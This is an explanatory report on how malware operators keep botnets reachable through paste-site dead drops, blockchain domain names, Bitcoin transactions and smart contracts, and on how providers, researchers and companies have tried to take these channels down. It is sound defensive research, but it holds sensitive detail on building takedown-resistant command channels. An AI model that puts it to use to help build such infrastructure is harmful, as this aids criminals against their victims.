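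Fuller and colleagues later looked specifically for dead drops in 100,000 Windows samples from 2012 to 2022. They traced data that the malware fetched from websites to see whether it used that data as the address of its next connection. The method recognised 23 of 25 samples known to use dead drops. In the full collection, it found 8,906 samples that used them, about 9%, from 110 families.

Pastebin accounted for 6,053 of these samples, most of them from 2021 and 2022. They relied on only 44 Pastebin posts, or about 138 samples per post on average, so deleting a single post could disable many copies of the malware. Google's services hosted 117 dead drops for 155 samples, so a deletion there would usually affect only one or two samples. These are counts of malware files, and neither study measured how many machines each file had infected.

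### How long the content stays online

When Yao and colleagues began contacting the services, 430 of their 893 malware samples still had working content online. On average, that content was created 253 days before the malware first appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus checks. During that time, the companies running the services probably had little reason to suspect the content.

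Detection didn't always lead to removal. The operators' files on GitHub last changed an average of 173 days after the malware reached VirusTotal, which suggests that operators were still maintaining them. A WordPress page from 2011 that held the address of a command server was still online in 2022.

The researchers reported 129 malicious items to 15 providers. These five received most of the reports:

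| Provider | Items reported | Items removed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastebin | 13 | 13 | 1 day |
| Discord | 21 | 17 | 2 days |
| Dropbox | 10 | 10 | 11 days |
| GitHub | 27 | 1 | 103 days |
| Google | 42 | 11 | 138 days |

By the time of the paper, the providers had removed 65 of the 129 items. Most of the rest were on GitHub and Google. The other providers had removed 53 of their 60 items within two weeks. Georgia Tech (2023) later reported that 79.8% of the items had been removed, which would be 103.

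### What slows removal

Some providers make it hard to submit evidence. Yao and colleagues had traced each item to the malware that used it, but Google let them only flag the item, not attach the proof. They had no part in the review and could not answer questions. Better communication alone does not guarantee speed, since GitHub kept the researchers informed but still took more than three months.

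An outsider who finds malware using a provider's service must first persuade the provider to act. Google's response to GRIDTIDE was easier in this respect because its own investigators had found the malware and could trace it to the accounts it used.

Handling reports one item at a time also misses related content. On Pastebin, the researchers started with one post used by a malware family called Ursu and found 46 more by the same user, one of which led them to a second account with more posts. As a result, Pastebin removed 76 additional posts. The original post had a publicly displayed count of about 793,000 views. That count can overstate the number of victims, because one infected machine can fetch a post many times and web crawlers visit too, but it was high enough that it could have prompted an earlier look.

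Some content malware uses is legitimate. One family downloaded a popular networking program from its developers' GitHub page, and another fetched an ordinary cryptocurrency miner. Deleting those projects would have harmed their users, so the researchers did not count them as malicious.

Operators can also move to a new account or service, as Yao and colleagues documented in four malware families. One family had kept a file on GitHub in May 2021, and by September a file with the same name was on Discord. A provider that removes a file doesn't normally tell its competitors what to look for, and the researchers recommended that providers share this information.

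### Searching for dead drops before anyone reports them

Fuller and colleagues developed a way for providers to find dead drops themselves. An operator can change the server's address in a new post, but existing bots can only decode the post in the way their malware specifies. The researchers extract those decoding steps from one malware sample and apply them to other posts on the same service. If a post decodes into an internet address already on a list of malicious servers, it is probably a dead drop.

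Researchers used the decoding steps from Mudrop, malware that read its server's address from a WordPress blog, to find three more blogs with disguised addresses, each leading to a different server. A search for copies of the original text would have missed them.

Operators reuse the same few techniques, so the method doesn't need separate decoding steps for every malware family. Seven sets of steps covered all 8,906 samples. The researchers applied such steps to a public collection of network traffic and found 72 previously unknown dead drops on 11 services. These dead drops led to 67 server addresses, 43 of which were still online. Providers removed 68 of the 72 dead drops after the researchers reported them, a far better result than in the 2023 study. The better method may not explain the whole improvement, because the two sets of reports covered different content and different mixes of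 providers.

The four items that stayed online may have been harmless, since the researchers could not see who owned them or why. All four used a single, simple encoding, which legitimate users also have reasons to use. The method can also miss a new dead drop if the server's address is not yet on any list, as happened in at least eight cases. It would not work for reading the orders in SesameOp's messages, which were properly encrypted and contained no server address to check.

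Providers would also have to scan their customers' content. Fuller and colleagues note that Discord already scans files and that Google scans for images of child abuse. Checking public Pastebin posts for commands seems a modest extension of this, but searching private spreadsheets for them would be much more intrusive.

### When removal is enough

Deleting a dead drop is most disruptive when the malware has no backup. None of the 6,053 samples that used Pastebin had a backup dead drop, so once its post was deleted, a bot could no longer get a new server address from a dead drop. Fuller and colleagues estimate that the removals they arranged disrupted at least 6,674 samples.

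Operators can use several pages at once so that removing one does not cut off their bots. Gen Digital's *Inside the JDownloader supply chain attack* describes a bot with six dead-drop pages and no built-in server address. The operator can use any surviving page to send the bots to a new server, so defenders have to get all six removed.

Of the 8,906 samples, 1,199 had a backup dead drop. All but five used websites that display blockchain records, and the backup was often a second such website showing the same record. The companies running these websites could refuse the bots' requests but could not delete the record.

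## Blockchain domain names

A blockchain is a database that many computers copy and update together, with no single organisation in charge. Once an operator records a name and a server's address on a blockchain, no registrar or registry can withdraw the name. The bots still have to read the record, usually through a server that someone else runs. Defenders have had most of their success by pressuring the people who run those servers.

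### How a blockchain records a name

Namecoin and Emercoin, launched in 2011 and 2013, are modified copies of Bitcoin that exist mainly to store names. Namecoin's names end in .bit, and Emercoin's end in .bazar, .coin, .emc or .lib. To register a name, a user pays a small fee and sends out a transaction, signed with a private key, that contains the name and its record. The record can give an IP address, as a DNS record can. Participating computers add the transaction to their copies of the blockchain, and afterwards they accept a change to the name only if the owner has signed it with the same key.

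The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), whose names end in .eth, dates from 2017. It runs on Ethereum, a general-purpose blockchain that can store smart contracts, programs that hold data and return it on request. One contract registers the name and points to a second contract, where the owner stores the name's records. Every registration or change requires a transaction fee, called gas, but anyone can read a record for free.

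Someone who registers a .bit name is in effect their own registrar, according to Eitzman, Goody and Valdez (2018) in *How the Rise of Cryptocurrencies Is Shaping the Cyber Crime Landscape*. The registrant doesn't have to give a real name or address. A company that sells blockchain names can't alter one after the sale because it doesn't have the buyer's key. Randall and colleagues note an exception for customers who let a business, such as a cryptocurrency exchange, keep their key. That business could seize the name, but a careful malware operator would not use such a service.

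Because the records are permanent, they also help defenders. The blockchain keeps a name's old address after the owner changes it, and it shows which other names the same wallet has bought. *Beating the Blockchain* (2018) used such records to identify further servers belonging to known malware families, including Smoke Loader and Neutrino.

### From bot to gateway to server

Suppose a bot is programmed to find its command server at example.bit. An ordinary resolver can't find the address, because the DNS root servers have no entry for .bit and reply that the name doesn't exist. The bot therefore sends its query to a gateway, a service that reads the blockchain for machines that don't have a copy. The gateway finds the record and returns the server's address, and the bot connects.

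| Step | DNS name | Blockchain name | What defenders can do about the blockchain name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot sends a query | To a resolver, usually its internet provider's | To a gateway, often at an address built into the malware | Block or divert the query on the network |
| Someone answers it | The resolver | The gateway | Persuade or compel the gateway to refuse the name, or shut the gateway down |
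| Finding the record | The root servers and the registry point to a name server | The gateway reads a copy of the blockchain | Very little, unless the bot reads the blockchain itself |
| Holding the record | One organisation's name servers | Every full copy of the blockchain | Almost nothing |
| The bot connects | To the command server | To the command server | Disconnect, seize or null-route the server |

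Some internet providers divert all DNS queries to their own resolvers. This unintentionally blocks lookups of blockchain domain names, because a query meant for a gateway goes to the ordinary DNS and fails. Other networks let the query through. Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blocklists, warns that these names bypass the DNS filters that protect many companies, because the bot never queries the company's resolver. It recommends blocking at the network routing level as an added protection.

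A gateway usually belongs to one company or group, which a court can order to stop resolving a name. Defenders are then in roughly the same position as with DNS. However, gateway operators may be less willing to help than registrars, because many people in the blockchain world object to any censorship.

Criminals knew that a gateway run by someone else might block them. Eitzman and colleagues found that many had set up their own gateways or bought access to one, and that some bulletproof hosting companies had added .bit support for these customers. But a private gateway is an ordinary server that defenders can disconnect. If the malware contains only that server's address, disconnecting it can cut the operator off from the malware, which is what blockchain domains were supposed to prevent.

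### Bots that read the blockchain themselves

Randall and colleagues at first assumed that malware needed a gateway. A full Ethereum node (a computer that keeps and checks the whole blockchain) needs a fast processor and a solid-state drive, which would rule out most infected machines. They changed their minds because of light clients, which fetch records from other participants without checking every transaction or storing the full history. Light clients run on phones and laptops and are small enough to include in malware.

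A light client must first find other participants through bootstrap nodes, computers that introduce newcomers to the network. Ethereum's software comes with a list of them, while Bitcoin publishes some through DNS. Defenders could try to disable these nodes, but this would cut new users off from everything on that blockchain, including their money, because a bootstrap node cannot block just one name or just the naming system. There may also be many of these nodes, and anonymous volunteers in many countries may run them.

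Network owners can still block the addresses of known bootstrap nodes. If malware relies on a built-in list and every address on it stops working, the infected machines can no longer receive commands, just as if they had relied on a single fixed server that went down.

Only a small blockchain could conceivably be taken over. Participants called miners contribute computing power to decide which transactions to accept, and anyone with more than half of that power can rewrite the records. In 2014, one group of miners, F2Pool, consistently had more than 60% of Namecoin's computing power and sometimes 75%. Randall and colleagues found no sign that F2Pool had misused its majority. They suggested that a court might compel such a group to redirect malicious names, but expected this to be difficult.

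A command server with a blockchain domain name is as exposed as any other server. Joker's Stash, a shop for stolen payment card data, used blockchain names so that nobody could take its address away. ReliaQuest's *What happened to Joker's Stash?* reports that its sites nevertheless displayed a police seizure notice for a time, and then a "server not found" error. This did not require changing the blockchain. As with DNS, however, an owner who still controls the name can point it at a new server.

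### Misdirected queries as a measure of malware

Randall and colleagues could not directly count how often bots looked up blockchain names, because reading a blockchain leaves no record. Instead, they counted queries for these names that were mistakenly sent to the ordinary DNS, where they may reach one of the root servers. Some malware routinely makes this mistake. One Neutrino sample tried Google's public resolver before any of the servers that could have answered.

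The researchers obtained the queries that reached one of the root servers, B-root, on October 19, 2021, and from April 16 to 30, 2022. Most blockchain names in the April sample appeared only once. Two groups stood out:

- 66 .bit names received heavy traffic on every day of the sample. At least one antivirus service on VirusTotal considered 48 of them malicious.
- About 39,000 .bazar names appeared on most or all days. Nearly all were strings of letters matching the DGA of BazarLoader, malware that installs other malware. Only 38 did not look random, and VirusTotal had warnings for 23 of those.

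*TrickBot BazarLoader In-Depth* (Morrow and Caspi, 2020) explains that BazarLoader got its name in April 2020 from its use of .bazar domains. The malware began with a few fixed names and later added a domain generation algorithm, which produces a new list every month. The April sample fell within one month, which would explain why the same names recurred.

The most requested names in October included ones that the researchers identified as used by the ransomware GandCrab, the password stealer KPOT, the banking malware RTM, Smoke Loader, CHESSYLITE, Team9 Loader, BazarLoader and Necurs. The two Necurs names they list received 1,505 and 1,316 queries that day, although Microsoft and its partners had acted against the botnet's ordinary domain names 19 months earlier.

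All of these queries failed. They show that infected machines were still trying to resolve the names, but not whether other bots were reaching a command server. The number of queries is also an unreliable measure of a botnet's size, because a bot that gets no answer may repeat its query many times, while one with a working gateway doesn't appear in the data.

*"Alternative" TLD Traffic at the Root* (Lloyd, Gañán and Tajalizadehkhoob, 2023) is a later measurement with the same limitation, but it adds evidence from the blockchain. It counted 941,364 misdirected .bazar queries from only 673 addresses in one week of August 2023. About 97% were for names that nobody had registered, as expected from a domain generation algorithm. But somebody had registered three of that month's BazarLoader names in a single transaction. Google had reported in March 2022 that criminals were replacing BazarLoader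 with a newer program, so either someone was still using BazarLoader or someone else, perhaps a researcher, had bought the names.

Lloyd and colleagues wondered why malware would need a domain generation algorithm if nobody can take its names down. One likely reason is that gateways and network owners can still block individual names. The three known versions of BazarLoader's algorithm produced 2,160, 12,996 and 31,768 names a month. With that many names, a blocklist of those already seen in use would be much less effective than one computed from the algorithm.

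### Few legitimate users

A defender who blocks all of .bit or .bazar inconveniences very few people. A 2015 study by Kalodner and colleagues found that, four years after Namecoin's launch, only 28 of its 120,000 registered names led to a website with meaningful content. Most of the others appeared to belong to squatters, who register names in the hope of selling them. Later work found that speculators on Namecoin and Emercoin had registered the names of many of the world's thousand most popular websites, and that most of these names led to pornography.

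In 2021, Casino and colleagues checked the IP addresses in Namecoin and Emercoin records against several security services. At least one service had flagged more than half of them as malicious. The researchers then looked for addresses connected to the flagged ones, for example through a shared wallet, name or email address. Only 28% of Namecoin's addresses and 8% of Emercoin's had no such connection.

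These figures probably overstate the share of malware. A warning from a single service may be wrong, and an innocent address can share a name with a malicious one if the name changed owners. Even so, Randall and colleagues thought Namecoin and Emercoin had so little legitimate content that defenders could reasonably block both systems entirely.

### OpenNIC stops answering for .bit

OpenNIC is a volunteer project that runs an alternative to the official DNS root. Its resolvers handle ordinary domain names as well as extra endings, which once included .bit. Malware authors took advantage of these resolvers because they were free and open to the public. Eitzman and colleagues examined a sample of AZORult, a password stealer. It checked whether its command domain contained ".bit" and, if so, queried ten OpenNIC addresses built into its code. Samples of several other malware families did much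 the same.

Security companies that saw malware contacting an OpenNIC resolver sometimes put the resolver on a blocklist. By August 2017, one OpenNIC volunteer worried that the hosting company OVH would keep suspending addresses that Spamhaus reported. Taylor (2017) told the project's mailing list that Spamhaus was now supplying a list of bad .bit names, and explained how to make a resolver block them. Each volunteer could decide whether to use the list. According to OpenNIC's *DNS Blacklisting API*, the list was meant for top-level domains that the project could not or did not want to control directly, and .bit was the main example.

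In June 2018, Oleg Khovayko, representing Emercoin's developers, reported that botnets were sending queries directly to two servers that Emercoin ran to supply OpenNIC with its records. Khovayko did not want to serve criminals and proposed accepting queries only from OpenNIC's main servers. Bachmeyer (2018), in *botnets mitigation*, replied that this would at best push the botnets onto OpenNIC's own resolvers, and suggested that Emercoin filter out known botnet names. Anyone who wanted unfiltered records could run the Emercoin software. Another member pointed out that OpenNIC's main servers were not allowed to block anything, and that the project would replace any server that did.

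Optional filtering did not relieve the pressure on OpenNIC's volunteers. According to a December 2018 proposal, reproduced in OpenNIC's (2019) ballot text, volunteers had their domains blocklisted, their email blocked and shutdown notices sent to them by their hosting providers. The proposer complained that none of the malware scanners had contacted the volunteers first. The proposer also suggested that police might hold OpenNIC responsible if somebody used .bit names to distribute child abuse material, but gave no example of this happening.

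That proposal did not lead to a vote, but a second one did. On June 25, 2019, members voted 13 to 2 to drop .bit, according to CriptoNoticias. After that, malware that relied only on OpenNIC's resolvers could no longer look up its .bit names, no matter how secure they were on the blockchain.

Namecoin's developers had also criticised the arrangement, because people who used OpenNIC to visit a .bit site might think they were using a decentralised system when they were trusting whoever ran the resolver. Namecoin's *OpenNIC does the right thing* (2019) welcomed the decision but acknowledged that .bit had attracted many of OpenNIC's users and that some would probably leave.

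Volunteers ran the resolvers independently, so no single person could have given the order, and no court or police force was involved. Fifteen votes were enough to decide the matter because the community was small and its members were tired of losing their email and hosting. OpenNIC still supported Emercoin, a similar system that malware authors could use. BazarLoader appeared the following year with .bazar names, but the sources do not establish whether the vote influenced that choice.

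### The action against BDNS

BDNS, short for Blockchain-DNS, was another public gateway for Namecoin and Emercoin. Its developers offered browser extensions and gave away names on both systems, according to B-DNS's *BDNS*. Mozilla's *Blockchain DNS*, the page for the Firefox extension, lists 600 users. Programs other than the browser extensions could also query BDNS, which made it useful to malware.

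In spring 2021, defenders took several steps against the BDNS gateway. BDNS reported that it had lost seven domain names and that one of its servers had been shut down without warning. DNS records show that one of the domains began pointing to Shadowserver's sinkhole on March 26. Spamhaus then told BDNS that it had blocklisted several of the gateway's addresses.

BDNS gave its users access to names that no registrar could withdraw, but its own servers used ordinary domain names. Defenders could therefore use the same methods against the gateway that they had long used against botnets.

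The gateway stayed online at first. BDNS said its extensions still worked through other servers, which it listed. It also moved some equipment to PRQ, a Swedish hosting company that promises to keep content online despite outside pressure as long as it is legal in Sweden. The blocklist seems to have had a wider effect than the loss of the domains, because BDNS acknowledged that it might still be unreachable in parts of the world.

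By August 2022, none of the servers on BDNS's list worked. Randall and colleagues concluded that defenders should find all of a gateway's servers and disable them together, as they would with a botnet's domains. Randall and colleagues do not say why the remaining servers stopped working, so the 2021 action may not have been the cause. No one reported how many bots had been using the gateway, which would be the best measure of the effect of its loss.

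### Ethereum's fees, then and now

In 2022, Randall and colleagues found no malware using Ethereum names. The root-server data contained fewer than 400 different ENS names a day, and VirusTotal had no record of any name that received more than ten queries. The researchers attributed the lack of malware partly to cost. During their experiments, Ethereum transactions cost between $60 and $140, though they acknowledged that fees were unusually high at the time. A transaction on Namecoin or Emercoin could cost a few cents. In late 2015, a criminal selling software for .bit names advertised a price of less than one cent per registration.

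High fees made Ethereum names expensive for defenders too. abuse.ch's *.bit* puts the price of a Namecoin name at about 2.4 cents, so registering all 86,000 .bit names that defenders computed for Necurs would have cost around $2,000. The same number of Ethereum names, at $60 to $140 each, would have cost between $5 million and $12 million.

Ethereum's fees have since fallen sharply. In February 2026, ENS (2026) reported that the average gas fee for registering a name, excluding the price of the name itself, had fallen from nearly $5 to less than five cents in a year. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026) gives two main reasons. Most transactions have moved to separate networks that use Ethereum only to store a compressed record of their activity, and Ethereum doubled the capacity of each block of transactions during 2025. By May 2026, a simple payment typically cost a few cents or less.

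On December 12, 2025, Kimwolf, the botnet of more than 1.8 million devices, started using an ENS name. XLab attributes the change to repeated takedowns of the botnet's ordinary domains, not to lower transaction fees. The lower fees made the change easier, but even 2022 fees might not have deterred an operator with so many bots, because one name and an occasional change of address would have cost a few hundred dollars. The 2022 fees were a much bigger obstacle to small criminals and to malware that needed a new name every day.

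Randall and colleagues had also expected Ethereum names to remain manageable for defenders until they were cheap, easy to use and popular with the public. But programs look up ENS names through RPC endpoints, the same gateways that cryptocurrency wallets and many other programs use to read the Ethereum blockchain. Blocking these gateways would therefore harm legitimate users even if hardly anyone used a .eth name to find a website.

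The researchers were also optimistic because a server's address might stand out. Of the 667,369 ENS names they sampled, most led to cryptocurrency wallets or short pieces of text, and only 17 had records in the format meant for DNS data. Kimwolf's operators disguised their server's address and stored it in a text record, where it was less conspicuous.

XLab's statement that this channel could not be blocked is true of the blockchain record, but the bots still need a gateway to read it. In February 2026, Unit 42 found a version of Kimwolf that contained the addresses of five legitimate public gateways and tried them in random order. Any of the five companies could refuse requests for the botnet's name, but the bots would still get the record as long as one company answered. Unit 42 advises organisations to watch for unusual requests to these gateways instead of blocking all access to them.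 A television box has little reason to read the Ethereum blockchain, so such requests are a useful sign of infection.

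## Server addresses and code stored in blockchain transactions and smart contracts

Kimwolf's operators registered an Ethereum name and stored their server's address under it. Operators can also store the server's address without a naming system, in an ordinary transaction or a smart contract they own. The malware then contains a wallet or contract address instead of a domain name. It reads its server's domain or IP address, and sometimes more malicious code, directly from the blockchain, whereas Cerber and Doki computed a domain name.

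### Glupteba's announcements in Bitcoin

Glupteba was a botnet of Windows computers whose operators stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency and sold access to victims' internet connections. Its bots received commands from ordinary web servers, but from at least 2019 they also had a backup. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* explains that when those servers did not respond, the bots looked for a replacement server's address on the Bitcoin blockchain.

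A Bitcoin transaction can carry a message of up to 80 bytes in a field called OP_RETURN. To announce a new server, the operators encrypted its domain name and put the result in a transaction sent from a Bitcoin address hardcoded in the malware. A bot fetched that address's latest transaction from a public website that displays Bitcoin records, decrypted the message with a key built into the malware, and connected to the domain.

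Anyone who took the malware apart could recover the key and read the announcements too, but, as with Cerber, they could not forge one without the operators' private key.

Glupteba's encryption became weaker over time. In 2019 it used AES, a strong standard cipher. By 2022 it used a simple scheme that combined each message with the word "cheesesauce", according to the security company Nozomi Networks. Lack of space may explain the change. The operators had begun to announce Tor addresses, which are 62 characters long, but the AES version needed 28 of the 80 available bytes for other data, which left 52 for the domain name.

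### Google's action and Glupteba's return

In December 2021, Google and several infrastructure companies, including Cloudflare, took down Glupteba's servers and put warning pages in front of its domains. Over the previous year, Google had closed 1,183 accounts, 908 cloud projects and about 63 million Google Docs connected with distributing the malware. It also sued two men, believed to be in Russia, whom it accused of running the botnet. Google warned that the operators would probably try to regain control through the Bitcoin backup.

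The operators tried at once. In Nozomi's timeline, they registered three domains on December 6 and announced them in Bitcoin transactions, one a day over the next three days. They announced two Tor addresses on December 12 and 13, and two more ordinary domains by December 29. Then the announcements stopped for five months. Nozomi believes Google's action cut this campaign short.

Nozomi reconstructed the history of Glupteba's campaigns by trying to decrypt the OP_RETURN data in every Bitcoin transaction with the known keys, and by checking more than 1,500 Glupteba samples for Bitcoin addresses. The text of its report describes 15 addresses in four campaigns, but the tables list 24. Seventeen of the 24 belong to a campaign that began in June 2022, and four belong to the campaign of late 2021. The 2022 campaign also used about ten times as many Tor servers.

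Nozomi concluded that Google had most likely not severely damaged the operation, but Google reported a 78% fall in the number of infected machines, according to SecurityWeek's *Glupteba Botnet Still Active Despite Google’s Disruption Efforts*. Both can be right, because Nozomi counted announcements, which operators can make cheaply however few bots they have left, while Google counted machines. Qrator Labs' *Exploring Aeternum C2* (2026) puts the botnet at more than one million machines before the action, so a 78% fall would leave at least 220,000.

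Google had also closed the accounts that spread the malware, which would have reduced new infections even if every existing bot had found its new server. The fall therefore doesn't show that the Bitcoin channel failed. The botnet also kept infecting new machines. Unit 42 describes a campaign that continued into 2023 and reached organisations in countries from Brazil to Nepal.

Google won its lawsuit. The defendants had offered to provide information about the botnet's Bitcoin addresses if Google paid them $1 million each and did not report them to the police. Google regarded this as attempted extortion and notified law enforcement.

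### A server address that anyone could change

The operators of a smaller botnet, which mined the cryptocurrency Monero on hijacked servers, encoded their backup server's address in the amounts of Bitcoin payments, a method with a serious flaw. Saias (2021) reports in *Bitcoins, Blockchains, and Botnets* that the internet company Akamai noticed the method in December 2020. An IP address consists of four numbers from 0 to 255, and the malware calculated two of them from each of the last two payments involving a certain wallet.

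The calculation included payments into the wallet, and anyone can pay into a Bitcoin wallet. If a stranger sent one satoshi (a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), the malware would calculate an invalid address. The operators would then have to send two payments of the right amounts to repair it. Defenders could also send amounts that encoded the address of a sinkhole. Saias worked out the price of each move in February 2021:

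| Purpose of the payment | Amount in satoshis | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the address | 1 | $0.0004 |
| Restore the operators' address | 43,262 | $16.50 |
| Replace it with a sinkhole's address (Saias's example) | 29,266 | $11.15 |

At these prices, a defender could corrupt the address 2,500 times for $1. If the operators repaired it every time, they would spend $41,250 (2,500 × $16.50).

That comparison overstates the defender's advantage because it leaves out transaction fees and assumes that the operators make a separate repair after each corruption. With a fee of, say, $5 per transaction, one corruption would cost about $5, and one repair, which takes two transactions, would cost $26.50. The operators would then pay about five times as much as the defender, not 41,000 times. Saias estimated that the botnet had mined well over $30,000 in three years, or somewhat more than $27 a day,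 so daily repairs would still have taken much of its income.

Saias did not report sending such payments, but other researchers had already tried this on similar malware. Eisenkraft and Olshtein (2019), in *Pony’s C&C servers hidden inside the Bitcoin blockchain*, described banking malware that used Bitcoin to find the servers of Pony, a password stealer. Taniguchi and Doerr (2021), in *How Did the Adversaries Abusing Bitcoin Blockchain Evade Our Takeover*, recount what happened when their team paid into the wallet and redirected the bots to a sinkhole.

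They did this three times in August 2020. The operators took two days to restore their address after the first takeover and about seven hours after the second. After the third, on August 19, they stopped until September 1. The researchers reported 17 days offline in total, though the payment times they list indicate about 15. They estimated that they had prevented $2 million in damage.

When the operators returned, they had changed the malware to read only payments sent from the wallet, as Cerber had done, so the researchers could no longer interfere.

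The Bitcoin network sometimes confirmed the operators' two payments in the wrong order, which gave the bots a wrong address. Spacing the payments out avoided this, but an update could then leave the bots without a working address for more than two hours. Fees rose sharply after May 2020, and the operators moved their updates to the night, when transactions were cheaper. They made their last update on January 13, 2021. Taniguchi and Doerr conclude that the operators gave up because the channel was no longer worth the cost.

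### EtherHiding

An OP_RETURN message is too short to hold much of a program, but smart contracts on Ethereum and similar blockchains can store far more. In September 2023, criminals began using these contracts to store malicious code, a technique researchers call EtherHiding. Google published two reports about EtherHiding on October 16, 2025, each covering a different group.

*New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes UNC5142, Google's label for a criminal group that spreads password-stealing malware. The group breaks into ordinary WordPress websites and adds a short script to them. The script runs in each visitor's browser and fetches the contents of the group's smart contract through a gateway to BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that works much like Ethereum. The browser then displays a fake error message or security check that tricks the visitor into installing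 the malware.

The contract in this case directs compromised web pages rather than bots, but it solves the same problem. The group can't easily edit thousands of pages whenever it loses a server, so the pages have to look up the current server.

Reading a contract is free and creates no transaction. An investigator who examines the blockchain can therefore see every change the group made to the contract, but not how many victims' browsers read it.

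UNC5142 could change the data stored in its smart contract by sending a transaction and paying a fee. Nobody can alter a contract's program once it is on the blockchain, but the program can store data separately and include a function for replacing it. UNC5142 controlled that function through its own wallet.

In November 2024 the group moved from one contract to a set of three. The script on the websites always starts with the first contract, which supplies the address of the second. The second supplies code to examine the visitor's system, and the third holds the settings that change most often, such as the address of the fake page and the key to decrypt it. The group could redirect all its compromised pages by updating only those settings in a single transaction. Google had found about 14,000 such pages by June 2025.

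An update usually cost between $0.25 and $1.50. The group first put about $66 into the wallet that controlled its main set of contracts, enough for 44 to 264 updates. Google saw the last update on July 23, 2025, and does not know whether the group stopped or changed its methods.

### North Korea's use of two blockchains

UNC5342, a North Korean group, has used EtherHiding since February 2025. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) reports that UNC5342 was the first government-backed group Google had seen use the technique. The group's members pose as recruiters, offer software developers jobs, and ask them to complete a coding test whose files contain malware.

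That malware fetches a program called JADESNOW from a contract on BNB Smart Chain. JADESNOW then retrieves a backdoor that the group has stored in the data attached to ordinary Ethereum transactions. The backdoor connects to a conventional command server and lets the group steal files, passwords and cryptocurrency.

The group updated its BNB contract more than 20 times in the first four months, at an average of $1.37 per update, or roughly $30 in total. Kojusner and colleagues found the use of two blockchains unusual and suggested that separate North Korean teams might be responsible for different stages of the attack. Using two blockchains also let the group move a stage to whichever network had lower fees.

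### EtherRAT and the ClearFake contracts

Sysdig's *EtherRAT* (2025) describes malware that the security company recovered from a compromised web application on December 5, 2025, two days after the disclosure of the software flaw the attackers used to get in. EtherRAT gives an intruder lasting control of a machine and reads its command server's address from an Ethereum contract every five minutes.

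EtherRAT sends each request to nine public gateways at once and accepts the majority answer. Security Affairs' *New EtherRAT backdoor surfaces in React2Shell attacks tied to North Korea* quotes Sysdig's explanation that this prevents a single gateway from redirecting the bots to a sinkhole. If all nine replied, at least five would have to give the same false address to redirect them. The vote does not similarly protect against gateways that refuse to answer.

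Sysdig noticed overlaps between the malware and North Korean tools, but Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Exploit Campaigns Tied to North Korean Cyber Intrusion Tactics* notes that groups may have shared the tools. In March 2026, the security company eSentire investigated another intrusion, at a retail business, in which attackers had installed the malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EtherRAT Techniques Bypass Security Via Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026).

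Trend Micro's *Smart Contracts for C&C* describes another intrusion, from May 2026. An employee of a Trend Micro customer visited a Swiss leisure website that attackers had compromised as part of ClearFake, a campaign that Google associates with UNC5142. Tricked by a fake security check, the employee ran a command that installed two data-stealing programs.

The attack used four contracts, all created from one wallet. The oldest was almost a year old. They were on BNB Smart Chain's test network, where developers test software with free coins that have no value, so updating the contracts cost the operators nothing. One contract stored a list of victims, which the script used to avoid showing the fake check to the same person again.

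### Aeternum, as advertised and as found

In December 2025 a seller began advertising a botnet program called Aeternum on criminal forums. SecurityWeek's *Aeternum Botnet Loader Employs Polygon Blockchain C&C to Boost Resilience* reports that the seller described it as running entirely on smart contracts. The contracts are on Polygon, a blockchain similar to Ethereum, and hold the commands themselves, not just the address of a server that issues them.

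Qrator Labs based its February 2026 account on the seller's documents and screenshots. It concluded that Aeternum had removed the weakness that let Google disrupt Glupteba, because no ordinary server came first and the blockchain was not merely a backup. Unit 42's *The Permanent Threat*, published that August, examined three samples of malware associated with Aeternum and found a less self-sufficient system:

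| | Seller's material | Unit 42's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Other services needed | None for issuing commands | GitHub, Pastebin, Telegram and ordinary servers and domains |
| Gateways | More than 50 | 21 addresses at 16 providers, in one sample |
| Secrecy of commands | Encrypted | Some encrypted so weakly that outsiders can read them, others not encrypted |
| Delivery time | Two to three minutes to all bots online | No measurement |
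| Cost | $1 for 100 to 150 commands | No measurement |

One sample read a command to download a file from GitHub. The file was a genuine copy of PuTTY, a common administration tool, so the operators were probably testing. But the sample also downloaded a malicious file from GitHub and sent information about the infected machine to a Telegram account. Another sample got a Pastebin link from its contract, used the settings there to mine cryptocurrency, and sent data to an ordinary server. The remaining sample's contract held domain names, which registrars and registries can suspend.

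The encryption was weak because the malware derived the key from the contract's own address, which is public. Defenders who find a contract can therefore decrypt its commands. All three samples also requested data through the same contract function, whose identifier appears in every request, which makes Aeternum's traffic easier to recognise.

Unit 42's security products had recorded more than 29,000 detections by June 4, 2026. This shows that the malware is in use, but not how many machines it has infected, since one machine can trigger many detections.

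### Can defenders take these channels down?

Defenders cannot alter or remove a blockchain record, but they can interfere with malware's use of it. Chad Seaman, a researcher at Akamai, said of the Monero botnet's Bitcoin channel, "You can't take it down," in an article carried by Packet Storm, but Akamai also showed how to make the botnet's record useless with a payment of one satoshi. Trend Micro says no security company, registrar or police force can alter or remove the ClearFake contracts, and it advises its readers to block the gateway that the ClearFake script uses.

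Kojusner and colleagues report that UNC5142 and UNC5342 store data on blockchains that nobody controls, but both groups' malware reads it through companies that can monitor and refuse its requests.

When Google contacted the companies that UNC5342 was using, some acted quickly, but several did not respond. JADESNOW sends its requests to several services at the same time, so losing access to a few may not have stopped it. Google has not published figures on how many infections the cooperative companies prevented.

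If an organisation instead blocks access to gateways from its own network, the harm depends on which ones it blocks. Few people other than developers use a blockchain's test network, so blocking access to BNB's disrupts little legitimate use. The ClearFake operators gave up much of the protection that legitimate users would have provided when they chose this free network. Blocking the main Ethereum gateways, which eSentire suggests considering, would be harder for a company that deals in cryptocurrency.

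Most of this malware still needs an ordinary server, though the operators can publish a new address if defenders seize it. Bots in the Monero botnet checked their main server every half hour and consulted Bitcoin only if the server failed to respond normally. Saias pointed out that defenders could therefore keep existing bots from ever using the backup by taking over the main server with a sinkhole that kept sending normal responses. While Akamai was studying the botnet, China's industry ministry seized one of its domains.

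Defenders can also disrupt the UNC5142 and ClearFake attacks by cleaning the compromised websites. Once a site's owner removes the injected script, visitors to that site are safe from it, regardless of what the contract contains. But the roughly 14,000 infected pages require many separate repairs, and the group can break into other sites. UNC5142 also hosted its fake pages on a free Cloudflare service. Cloudflare could remove those pages but could not stop the group from quickly creating more.

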